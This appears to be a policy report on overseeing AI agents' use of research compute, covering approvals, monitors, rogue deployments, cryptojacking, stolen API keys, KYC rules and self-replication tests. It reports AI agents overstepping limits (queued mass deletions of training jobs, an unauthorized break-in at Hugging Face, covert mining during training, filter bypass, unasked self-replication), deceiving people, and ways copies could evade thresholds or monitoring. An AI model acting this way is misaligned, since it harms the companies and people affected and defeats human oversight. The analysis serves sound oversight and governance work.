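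The agents had far more time, since two people working a 40-hour week put in only 80 hours. Anthropic also reports that the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. But the agents designed every experiment. At $5 per accelerator-hour, $18,000 would buy 3,600 accelerator-hours, which the researcher with 128 accelerators could use in just over a day. One person's share would therefore cover a project of this size. That person would approve a question and a budget, and the agents would decide which jobs to run.

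People may also lose some of their advantage in choosing experiments. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong direction, and had Claude models suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better in 64% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview in April, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. Because the sample included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these percentages don't show that Claude makes better choices in general.

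Agents can also get more work out of a fixed share of accelerators by improving the code that runs on them. Anthropic regularly asks its newest model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Real training code has usually been optimized more than this test program, so the gains there are probably much smaller. Even so, a limit of 128 accelerators does not fix the number of experiments that can run on them in a day.

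### The scale of the work

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

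In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Assuming eight-hour workdays, that is about 25 hours of agent time per person each workday, or roughly one agent per researcher running day and night. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output, but the figure is based on how long the agents ran, and some of that time may have produced nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

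Use varies widely among researchers. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 a day, while those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures cover running the agents' own models, so the cost of any experiments the agents start would be extra.

OpenAI's researchers also ask each other for help less often. Posts have declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and a team that used to hold sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments has stopped. An Anthropic employee describes the same change as a loss of small favors that had kept people aware of one another. A colleague who helps fix a job learns what the job is for, though these favors were never meant as a check on what people ran.

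Anthropic uses a prototype called the R&D Automation Index to measure how much of its AI research and development is automated. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic based the ratings on its own records, such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that companies have no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today. The rise is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

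In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked all their actions before they took effect, making more than a billion decisions that month and blocking one action in 47,000. That comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions. At one minute per decision, human review would have required about 100,000 people working full time.

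A second system reads records of the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 records are flagged, which implies that a person sees roughly one record in every one to two million. That may be enough if the automatic systems choose the right 50, but nobody outside the company knows how many harmful actions there were or how many the monitors missed.

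Anthropic expects, in an essay, that human review will slow AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. The Decoder's account of the essay reports that this has already happened at Anthropic. A company in that position can slow down, find better ways to review, or review less, but competition makes it harder to slow down.

### The deletions that auto mode stopped

During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. According to Anthropic, the classifier in auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside the company, so the commands did not need a person's approval first.

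A team's share of accelerators does not protect against this kind of mistake, because it limits only how many accelerators a researcher can use, and deleting a job uses none. The cluster's permissions might have helped if, for example, they let researchers and their agents delete only their own jobs. Anthropic does not say whose jobs these were, why Claude wanted to delete them or whether the cluster would have accepted the commands.

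A week of training on 500 accelerators costs $420,000 at $5 per accelerator-hour, so the loss could have been expensive. Training jobs normally save their progress at intervals, so most of the work would probably have survived unless the deletions had also removed the saved files.

A tired engineer might well have approved the deletions, just as nearly all of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands late in a session. But the classifier also missed some dangerous commands. With 30,000 agents at work, one is likely to get a dangerous command past it eventually, and the company then has to rely on permissions, saved progress and backups.

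### A system that asks before every submission

Some research clusters do keep a person involved when an agent starts a job. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientists who share university clusters and research clouds. The system's agents write and run workflows, or series of linked jobs, such as cleaning the data from 24 patients and then comparing the results.

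The agent runs under the scientist's own identity and can do only what the scientist is allowed to do. It can freely read logs and edit files in the scientist's project folders, but it must ask before writing anywhere else, because an edit to its own settings could loosen the rules it works under. It must also ask before submitting any workflow, even if the scientist has switched off confirmation for ordinary commands.

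An agent was rebuilding the analysis behind the first image of a black hole when two runs failed because some required software packages were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the scientist's approval and submitted the workflow again. All 55 jobs succeeded less than an hour after the first failure, and the scientist had typed only two messages. Approval did not noticeably slow the work, partly because one decision covers a whole workflow, which can include hundreds of jobs. Another workflow, which reanalyzed gravitational-wave data, had 350.

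Thareja and colleagues have not yet allowed any kind of action under their "autopilot" setting, in which an agent acts without confirmation. They first want evidence that agents can do a particular task, such as resubmitting a repaired workflow, reliably and without correction. The system collects this evidence by recording what happens after each failed run and asking the scientist whether the agent's suggestion worked. They had no answers from scientists to evaluate when they wrote the paper.

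The system's users have mainly been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software. They had good reason to read the requests, so their experience doesn't show whether a busy scientist would still read them after several months. It may also be hard to prove from the records who took an action, because the scheduler treats an agent's job as the scientist's. NIST has warned of this problem with agents that act as their users.

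An AI company has different incentives from a university. A university has to divide its cluster fairly among outside users and account for what each of them does. An AI company owns the machines, employs both the researcher and any approver, and wants results before its competitors get them. It could still adopt the rule for larger jobs. In the example of a researcher with 128 accelerators, it might let agents start any job that uses up to 16 and require the researcher's approval for larger ones.

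### Could agents keep themselves running?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined the possibility of a rogue deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. A rogue deployment would be more serious than an agent deleting the wrong jobs, which people will soon notice. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored agents.

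METR found small rogue deployments plausible, but not highly robust ones. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. The companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions. Its quality varied and METR found weaknesses in it, but METR judged that the models of that time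 would find it very hard to defeat.

On clusters where nobody approves individual jobs, a small rogue deployment would have to get past only the monitoring and the limits on a researcher's share of the cluster. The safeguard METR describes, a company's ability to investigate and shut down such a deployment, works only after somebody becomes suspicious.

METR is unusually open about the limits of its independence. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But when they had non-public information removed, METR mentioned the removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. It objected to removals only for fairly strong reasons, because it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its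 main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a reader cannot tell whether one was much easier to deceive than the others. METR stands by its conclusions, and its finding that small rogue deployments were plausible suggests it was not trying to please the companies. But the report is better evidence about the four companies as a group than about any one of them.

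### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses

In July, four months after METR's assessment period ended, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

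People had started the test, so this was not a rogue deployment from the outset, but nobody at OpenAI had permitted the attack or knew about it. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs the isolated environments in which its models train, and restored it with significant additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Some other research resumed under stronger controls. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning for its new model, Astra, went to testing the new safeguards.

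On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to restrict work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply the following changes for every 100 GPUs in use before the restrictions:

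| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | about 98 |

The restrictions greatly reduced the training of Astra, but the machines stayed in use because researchers had other work to run on them. OpenAI observes that computing power freed by new controls will naturally go to other research, and suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how to use it. OpenAI's leaders decided to stop one project, but they did not decide to reduce the total amount of AI training.

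OpenAI paused some work again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had also halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

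People at these companies can evidently stop whole projects, at considerable cost to their employers. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. An approver who reads a request before a job starts has a chance to prevent the first incident.

### What companies could report about their own approvals

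Chan and colleagues at GovAI propose 14 measurements of how automated AI research has become and whether people can still oversee it. They are interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Four of the measurements directly concern who decides what runs on a company's cluster.

| Measurement | What a company would report | Weakness |
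|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped decisions to launch training runs, divide computing power among teams or release models | Staff may understate AI's part |
| AI subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments, manipulate test results or hide misbehavior | Leaves out attempts that nobody detects |
| Distribution of computing power | Shares used for training, experiments, the company's own agents and customers | Companies may define the categories differently |
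| AI permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take, and which of them need human approval | Practice may differ from the written rule |

The simplest question about these clusters is whether an agent may start a training run without asking and, if so, how large a run. A permission list would show this, but OpenAI's September post does not include one. Chan and colleagues consider such a list fairly easy to compile, since a company that uses agents has to make these choices anyway. They also warn that exceptions might be easy to get and that "human approval could be perfunctory". A company could check whether approval is perfunctory by counting, as they also propose, how many faulty pieces of AI-generated work got past each level of human review.

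The survey on high-stakes decisions would include questions about whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. Companies could add these questions to the forms they already use to approve training runs. The answers would matter even if a person signed every form, because an AI-written memo could influence how a leader divides accelerators among teams, much as an agent's randomly chosen advice influenced the analysts.

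The companies themselves would supply most of these measurements, and they might understate how much they have automated if they feared regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations check the results or collect some of the data. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access to its internal systems comparable to what its own employees have. With that access, an evaluator could compare a permission list with the cluster's records of which jobs ran, who or what submitted them, and whether anyone approved them first.

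## Cryptomining on hijacked cloud accounts

Records of which jobs ran and who started them are most useful when the jobs were unauthorized. Cloud providers have dealt with such jobs for about a decade, because thieves use other people's accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Mining computers try enormous numbers of possible answers to a numerical puzzle, and the currency's network pays new coins to whoever finds a correct one. In this crime, known as cryptojacking, the thief keeps the coins and the account's owner pays for the machines.

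In most cases, a credential leaks, and a program uses it to create as many machines as the account allows and starts mining on them. The provider's software approves each machine because the credential is genuine and the account has quota left. The owner finds out from an alert or the bill, then revokes the credential and deletes the machines.

### How often intruders mine, and how soon

Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) examined 50 recently compromised instances and found that 86% were mining. Attackers also used 10% of the instances to scan the internet for further victims and 8% to attack other targets. Google's later reports give lower shares for mining, as cited in ADMIN Magazine's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure* for 2022 and in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024) for the two periods after that.

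| Report or period | What Google counted | Share involving mining |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 50 compromised instances | 86% |
| September 2022 | Compromised cloud accounts | 65% |
| Second half of 2023 | Intrusions | 65% |
| First half of 2024 | Intrusions | Nearly 59% |

The decline is hard to interpret because Google changed what it counted, and the first sample was small. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), intruders targeted data in 73% of cloud-related incidents in the second half of 2025, but this doesn't show that mining has become rare. The figure comes from the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and also covers other companies' clouds and online software. A company is more likely to hire investigators over stolen customer records than over a mining bill.

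Rosenblatt, an editor at Google Cloud, writes that intruders sometimes downloaded mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. This happened in 58% of the mining cases for which Google could reconstruct a timeline, according to a passage of its first threat report quoted by Hi-Network. ITPro's *Hacked Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* reports that Google concluded the intruders had scanned all of its internet addresses rather than picking particular customers. They broke into one vulnerable machine less than 30 minutes after its owner started it.

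In these cases the intruders took over machines that were already running. Creating new ones takes only slightly longer. The cloud security company Sysdig (2024) describes attackers who used one hijacked account to start more than 500 mining instances every 20 seconds.

### The campaign of November 2025

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025. The attackers used stolen credentials with near-administrator permissions and had miners running within ten minutes of first accessing an account.

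The thieves first looked up the account's quotas and checked what the credentials allowed. They then created 14 groups of machines under autoscalers, each set to start with 20 machines and grow to as many as 999, for a possible total of almost 14,000. In any ordinary account, the quotas stopped the groups well short of that total, and the thieves then started machines directly to use up whatever quota remained. They used both spot and ordinary machines because AWS sets separate quotas for the two.

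AWS points out that the thieves did not exploit a weakness in its services. Every check worked as designed, but only the quota limited the damage, by capping how much computing the account could use, whether the thieves or the owner requested it. A customer that had blocked machine types it never used would have further limited what the thieves could take, even though they held nearly full permissions.

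Monitoring software eventually detected the thieves because the credentials were being used from an unusual network and location, the API calls were unusual for those accounts, and some machines were contacting addresses that AWS associates with mining. AWS's engineers recognized a campaign when the same methods appeared in several customers' accounts, and AWS alerted the customers. AWS does not report how many accounts the thieves used, how long the miners ran or how much they cost. It has a commercial reason to describe its detection service as "highly effective", and its report leaves out any attacks that the service missed.

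Removing the miners took more than disabling the stolen credential. The thieves had changed a setting so that the owner's clean-up tools could not delete the machines straight away. They had also created a new user with its own key, apparently to send phishing emails.

### What victims pay

Cryptomining on a hijacked cloud account can profit the thief even when it costs far more than the coins are worth, because the victim pays the bill. Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, traced about $8,100 in coins to TeamTNT, a group that may consist of one person. He estimates that mining them cost the victims $430,000, or $53 for every $1 TeamTNT made.

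Lang and his colleagues at Sysdig estimated the victims' losses without seeing their bills. They found about 40 coins of Monero, a currency designed to be hard to trace, in digital wallets they could link to the group. They then mined Monero on rented AWS machines and found that one coin cost about $11,000 to produce. At that cost, 40 coins come to $440,000, close to the published total. The amount victims paid per dollar mined depends on Monero's price, which was around $200 in April 2022. At twice that price, it would have been about $27. The total is probably too low, because Lang could count only the wallets he had found.

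An honest customer would never run a program that earned $1 for every $53 spent, but a thief might, because someone else pays the bill. For the same reason, a thief could use a stolen account to run copies of an AI model that nobody would pay to run.

### How long it lasts

Security companies and providers have much better data on how fast mining starts than on how long it continues. The AWS campaign had lasted for weeks and was still going on when The Hacker News (2025) reported it in December, though the thieves may have held each account only briefly. Owners should notice large-scale mining because it is so expensive. ADMIN Magazine cites an estimate that one attack can run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in charges within days.

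Quieter intruders can stay far longer. Sysdig describes the group RUBYCARP, which had been using victims' computers for a decade, presumably moving from one to another. Google's 2026 report includes two espionage cases in which intruders went undetected for at least 18 months or kept their access for more than two years. These intruders wanted data, so they didn't need to start hundreds of machines. The same report mentions AWS keys, probably stolen in a 2022 breach, that still opened a victim's account in late 2025.

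All of these figures come from intrusions that somebody discovered. An intruder who ran two or three machines in a large company's account might never appear in them.

### Stealing the use of a hosted model

Thieves can also use an AI model without renting any machine. Many companies reach models such as Claude through an API. The provider runs the model on its own accelerators and charges for the text going in and out. Someone who steals a customer's API key can send requests at the customer's expense or sell access to others. Sysdig calls this LLMjacking, after large language models, and estimates that it can cost a victim more than $100,000 a day.

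At $5 per accelerator-hour, $100,000 would rent about 830 accelerators for a day. The thief doesn't need a quota for them, a place in a scheduler's queue or a copy of the model's weights. The remaining checks are the key itself, the provider's limits on how much text an account may process, any spending cap the customer has set, and any monitoring the provider does for misuse of the model.

Sysdig's 2024 figure is a worst-case cost, not what victims typically pay. There is less evidence on how common the theft is. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google report warns identity is weak link in cloud* that attackers are increasingly abusing AI services, but gives no number.

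A stolen key to a hosted model could spare an AI agent the hardest part of starting another copy of itself, which is getting accelerators to run the model. Even a thousand copies would need only ordinary cheap machines to run the programs that connect the model to its tools and send requests to the provider. But the provider can read every request and stop all the copies by disabling the key, whereas copies of Llama 3 70B on hijacked machines would keep running after the owner revoked the credential that started them.

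### An agent that mined during its own training

In one case, an AI system did the mining, and nobody had stolen an account. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to Alibaba, describes the training of an agent called ROME. Much of the training was reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing software. ROME worked in sandboxes, isolated environments where it could run commands. The team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and is meant to restrict each one's network access.

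During training, the agent used some of the accelerators assigned to it to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. Neither action was part of its tasks.

The team learned of this from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from the training results. The firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that broke security rules, and some of it looked like mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. When the alerts continued, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic occurred while the agent was running code. The records also contained the commands that had caused it.

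The cause is open to dispute. *Let It Flow* treats the mining as an unrequested result of reinforcement learning. Yet coins would not have improved the agent's score on a programming task, so it is unclear why training would have rewarded mining. The agent may have been imitating its training data, which included about a million software repositories, some of which probably contained mining programs. The evidence that the agent acted alone comes entirely from the team's own records. None of this supports the stronger claim that ROME wanted money or planned to use it.

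The case is still relevant to approval because ROME did not have to request a machine, a credential or more quota. The team had already given it accelerators for training. Any human approval came before the run, when people agreed to the training. The sandboxes' network limits evidently did not block everything, and a different system's firewall raised the alarm.

### How far mining resembles running a model

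Mining is easier to spread across stolen machines than a large AI model is. Each machine guesses independently, so a thousand ordinary processors in different accounts mine about a thousand times as fast as one, and a thief who loses one machine loses only that machine's share of the output. A copy of Llama 3 70B stored at two bytes per parameter needs at least two H100s with a fast connection between them, so a thousand scattered processors would be a poor substitute.

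Accelerators such as GPUs are also harder to get. Lang explains that TeamTNT mined Monero partly because most cloud machines have no GPU, although mining on GPUs would have paid better. AWS's default quota for GPU machines is zero, so a thief who hijacks a small shop's account usually can't start any, but a company that works with AI has already had its quota raised. The thieves in the 2025 campaign tried to start several types of GPU machine, though AWS doesn't say how many they got.

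Smaller models weaken this protection. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter and 4 GB at half a byte. The 4 GB version fits on a single modest GPU and can run slowly on an ordinary processor. A thief could also move the weights quickly, since the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B would take about two minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second.

A hijacked cloud account may be harder to detect when it runs an AI model than when it mines cryptocurrency. Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups* reports a test in which a miner raised a machine's processor use from an average of 13% to 100%. Such a jump is obvious on a web server but would be less noticeable on an AI company's accelerators, which are expected to be busy. Miners also have to send their results somewhere, often to addresses that security companies already know,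 and there is no equivalent list for copies of AI models.

Miners attract attention partly because they take as many machines as they can, since each one earns more coins. Someone who only wanted to keep one copy of a model running would have no reason to fill the quota. Two accelerators cost $240 a day, or about $7,200 a month. A company that spends $1 million a month on cloud computing might not notice an increase of 0.7%, and it probably wouldn't trigger an alert for unusual spending.

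Apart from quotas, the usual defense against mining has been to detect and stop it. In 2021, Google advised customers to set up alerts for high consumption. After the 2025 campaign, AWS recommended short-lived credentials, stronger login checks, narrower permissions, better monitoring and a rehearsed response. Neither suggested that a person approve each new machine. That is sensible for mining, because approval would delay every legitimate launch, while the harm from a miner is mostly a bill that stops growing when the miner is shut down. With a stolen copy of an AI model, however, a day before shutdown could be long enough to defraud people or break into other systems, and deleting the machine afterwards would not undo the harm.

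## What automation does to compute-based checks on AI reproduction

A check on AI reproduction works best before a copy starts. Several researchers have proposed a check carried out by compute providers, the companies that rent out computers or run large numbers of them. However, they designed it mainly for training very large models, and running a copy takes far less computing power.

### Checking the customer

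Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, asked the US government to require KYC checks like those at banks. A provider would track the total operations performed for each customer, which it can estimate from the chip-hours it bills. Before the total reached a set threshold, the provider would have to establish who runs and owns the customer's company, including anyone with a stake of 25% or more. It would check the answers against government registers and ask in general terms what the computing was for. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

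They prefer this to relying only on controls over chip sales, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, but nobody can recall a chip that has been exported.

Egan and Heim would initially set the threshold at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached it in 2023. Running a thousand copies of Llama 3 70B, on two accelerators each at $5 per accelerator-hour, costs $240,000 a day, so a customer could run them for almost seven months before spending $50 million. Cost only roughly tracks the number of operations, but a few dozen copies would clearly stay far below the threshold.

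Egan and Heim excluded the running of finished models from their proposal, but in a footnote they imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They recommend verifying that anyone who gets access to computing is a legitimate legal entity. They also mention a tiered version of their proposal, with light identity checks for all cloud customers and full checks for the largest. The light tier would matter more for AI reproduction, because it could cover an order as small as two accelerators.

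The history of bank regulation suggests that checks on cloud customers could be poorly enforced and expensive. According to Egan and Heim, US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. By 2022, US financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year to comply with rules against financial crime. Checking every small cloud customer as thoroughly as a bank checks a risky client would be hard to justify.

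*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into four roles for providers. They would protect models from theft, record who uses how much computing, verify what customers report, and refuse or withdraw service when customers break the rules. Airlines already do something similar for governments when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding. The paper's example of the last role is disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

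A provider would first have to recognize such a system. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can probably tell from billing and hardware data whether a large job is training a model or running one, and how much compute it uses. They can't see details such as a model's training data, however, unless they have access to the customer's code and data. A copy of Llama 3 70B that answers a shop's customers and one that defrauds people would both look like a model running on two accelerators.

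### Work split to stay below a threshold

Any threshold gives customers a reason to split their orders. Bank customers did this when banks had to report transactions over $10,000, and investigators called it structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers how an AI developer might do the same to avoid a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. The developer could run the parts one after another in different accounts, run them side by side, or disguise the training as another workload, such as a weather simulation.

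The proposed method has two stages. First, the provider checks each job's total operations, its speed and the traffic between its machines. It labels the job "training" if all three exceed set limits or the customer has declared the job to be training, and "potentially training" if only one or two exceed them. Second, software adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, including parallel ones that exchange a lot of data, and flags the customer for inspection if the sum or the combined speed is too high.

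For the first stage, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold. If a developer splits a run of 10^26 operations into 50 equal jobs, each has 2 × 10^24 operations, so the provider labels all 50 as suspicious, and together they reach the threshold. Splitting the run into 200 jobs would put each one below the limit on operations. But if the developer ran them in sequence and wanted to finish within 18 months, each would have to run fast enough to exceed the limit on speed. Disguising a training job doesn't help much either, because the developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations the training needs.

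Seferis and Fist have not tried the method on real jobs. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, and that these providers know their customers and share information. They also say the method would fail if the parts of a training run could work almost independently, because there would be little traffic to connect them.

Copies of a finished model already work independently. One copy of Llama 3 70B fits in a single machine, so it needs no traffic between machines. At the per-chip rate in Heim and Egan's example of a training run on 48,000 H100s, a copy on two H100s would take about 39 years to reach 10^24 operations. The method would correctly label the copy "non-training" and would not add its operations to those of the customer's other copies.

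A provider could look for copies more simply by counting each customer's accelerators, regardless of what the chips were running, but this would flag many ordinary businesses that run chatbots. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because so few companies can afford to train the largest models. That argument would not apply to the much larger number of companies that run them.

### The state of US law

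In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud computing. According to the law firm Blank Rome, US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could also have barred certain foreign customers. The identity check could have applied to a foreign customer who wanted only two accelerators, because it did not depend on order size, but it would not have applied to Americans.

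The proposal had not become law by March 2025, according to the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Lu (2025) still called it a draft that autumn in *Compute Monitoring*. By then, President Trump had revoked the Biden order behind the reports on training, though the identity checks came from an order issued in Trump's first term.

BIS has since approached the problem through chip exports. On 16 November 2026, it released an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule was scheduled to be published and take effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing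 power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this amount equals about 750 H100s, enough for 375 copies of Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight. Data centers already serving such companies have 90 days to get a license.

The rule introduces KYC checks indirectly. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers and their ownership. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve this before shipping the chips.

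The legal basis of the rule is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited providing computing power from the restricted chips to companies based in China, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains with some disbelief.

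The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January. Without waiting for the vote, Nvidia will stop selling chips to buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

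These measures concern which companies and countries get computing power, and hardly address what a customer runs on it. Someone using an American company's stolen account would look like an American customer.

### What a provider may look at

A provider would probably have to look inside a workload to tell a harmful copy from a harmless one, and US law may prevent the government from requiring that. *Compute Monitoring*, which Lu wrote as a law student at Stanford, distinguishes records about a job from the job's contents.

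The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, but courts have held that it does not protect records people give a company in the ordinary course of business, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu expects the same to apply to payment details and chip-hours. She argues that encrypted data is different because the customer has taken steps to keep it private, like someone locking a briefcase. The amendment normally restricts only the government. But if a law forced a provider to search customers' data when it had no reason of its own to do so, a court could treat the provider as an agent of the government.

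The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak. The government could probably require a provider to report that a job ran for 60 days on 48,000 chips, since this is plain fact. Courts might be stricter about requiring it to report whether a model could help with cyberattacks, because that is a matter of judgment. Lu also thinks that forcing a provider to write software to decrypt its customers' data would probably be unconstitutional, because courts have treated some computer code as speech.

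Much of this is untested. The FBI raised the question about code in 2016 when it tried to make Apple unlock an iPhone, but it got into the phone another way before the courts gave an answer. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption does not create Fourth Amendment protection, though Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital data.

If Lu is right, checking identities and counting accelerators are fairly safe legally, but inspecting the contents of a workload is not. The safer checks suit the regulation of large training runs, which stand out by their size, but they help much less with an AI copy running on two accelerators.

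### What AI systems have done in tests

Customer checks also have to deal with AI systems that try to get computing power for themselves. In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which separately tests the parts of AI reproduction, such as obtaining money and computers, getting model weights, starting a copy and keeping it running. In the institute's tests, five leading models of the time could rent machines from cloud providers but had trouble passing KYC checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

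The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeded in only 7% of independent attempts would also exceed 50%:

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52

An agent that can keep trying may need to succeed only once. Persistence would help it much less if a provider locked an account after two or three failed identity checks. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. Those models are now well over a year old, so their difficulty with know-your-customer (KYC) checks is weak evidence about current models.

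In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. They gave the agents realistic jobs, such as keeping a service running as demand changed, and let them start more copies of themselves to handle the load. More than half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency to replicate beyond what the task required. This behavior is much like that of an autoscaler with a badly chosen target, and a fixed maximum number of copies would have contained it. A KYC check would have been irrelevant because the agents already had the computers and the permission.

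Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could copy themselves by breaking into machines that it had deliberately made vulnerable. The success rate rose from 6% with earlier models to 81% with later ones. Real machines vary in how well their owners protect them, so 81% is not an estimate of how often an agent would succeed on the internet. The increase is more informative than the rate itself. A provider's identity check does least to prevent this kind of copying, because the agent never becomes a customer.

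### Which steps would stop a copy

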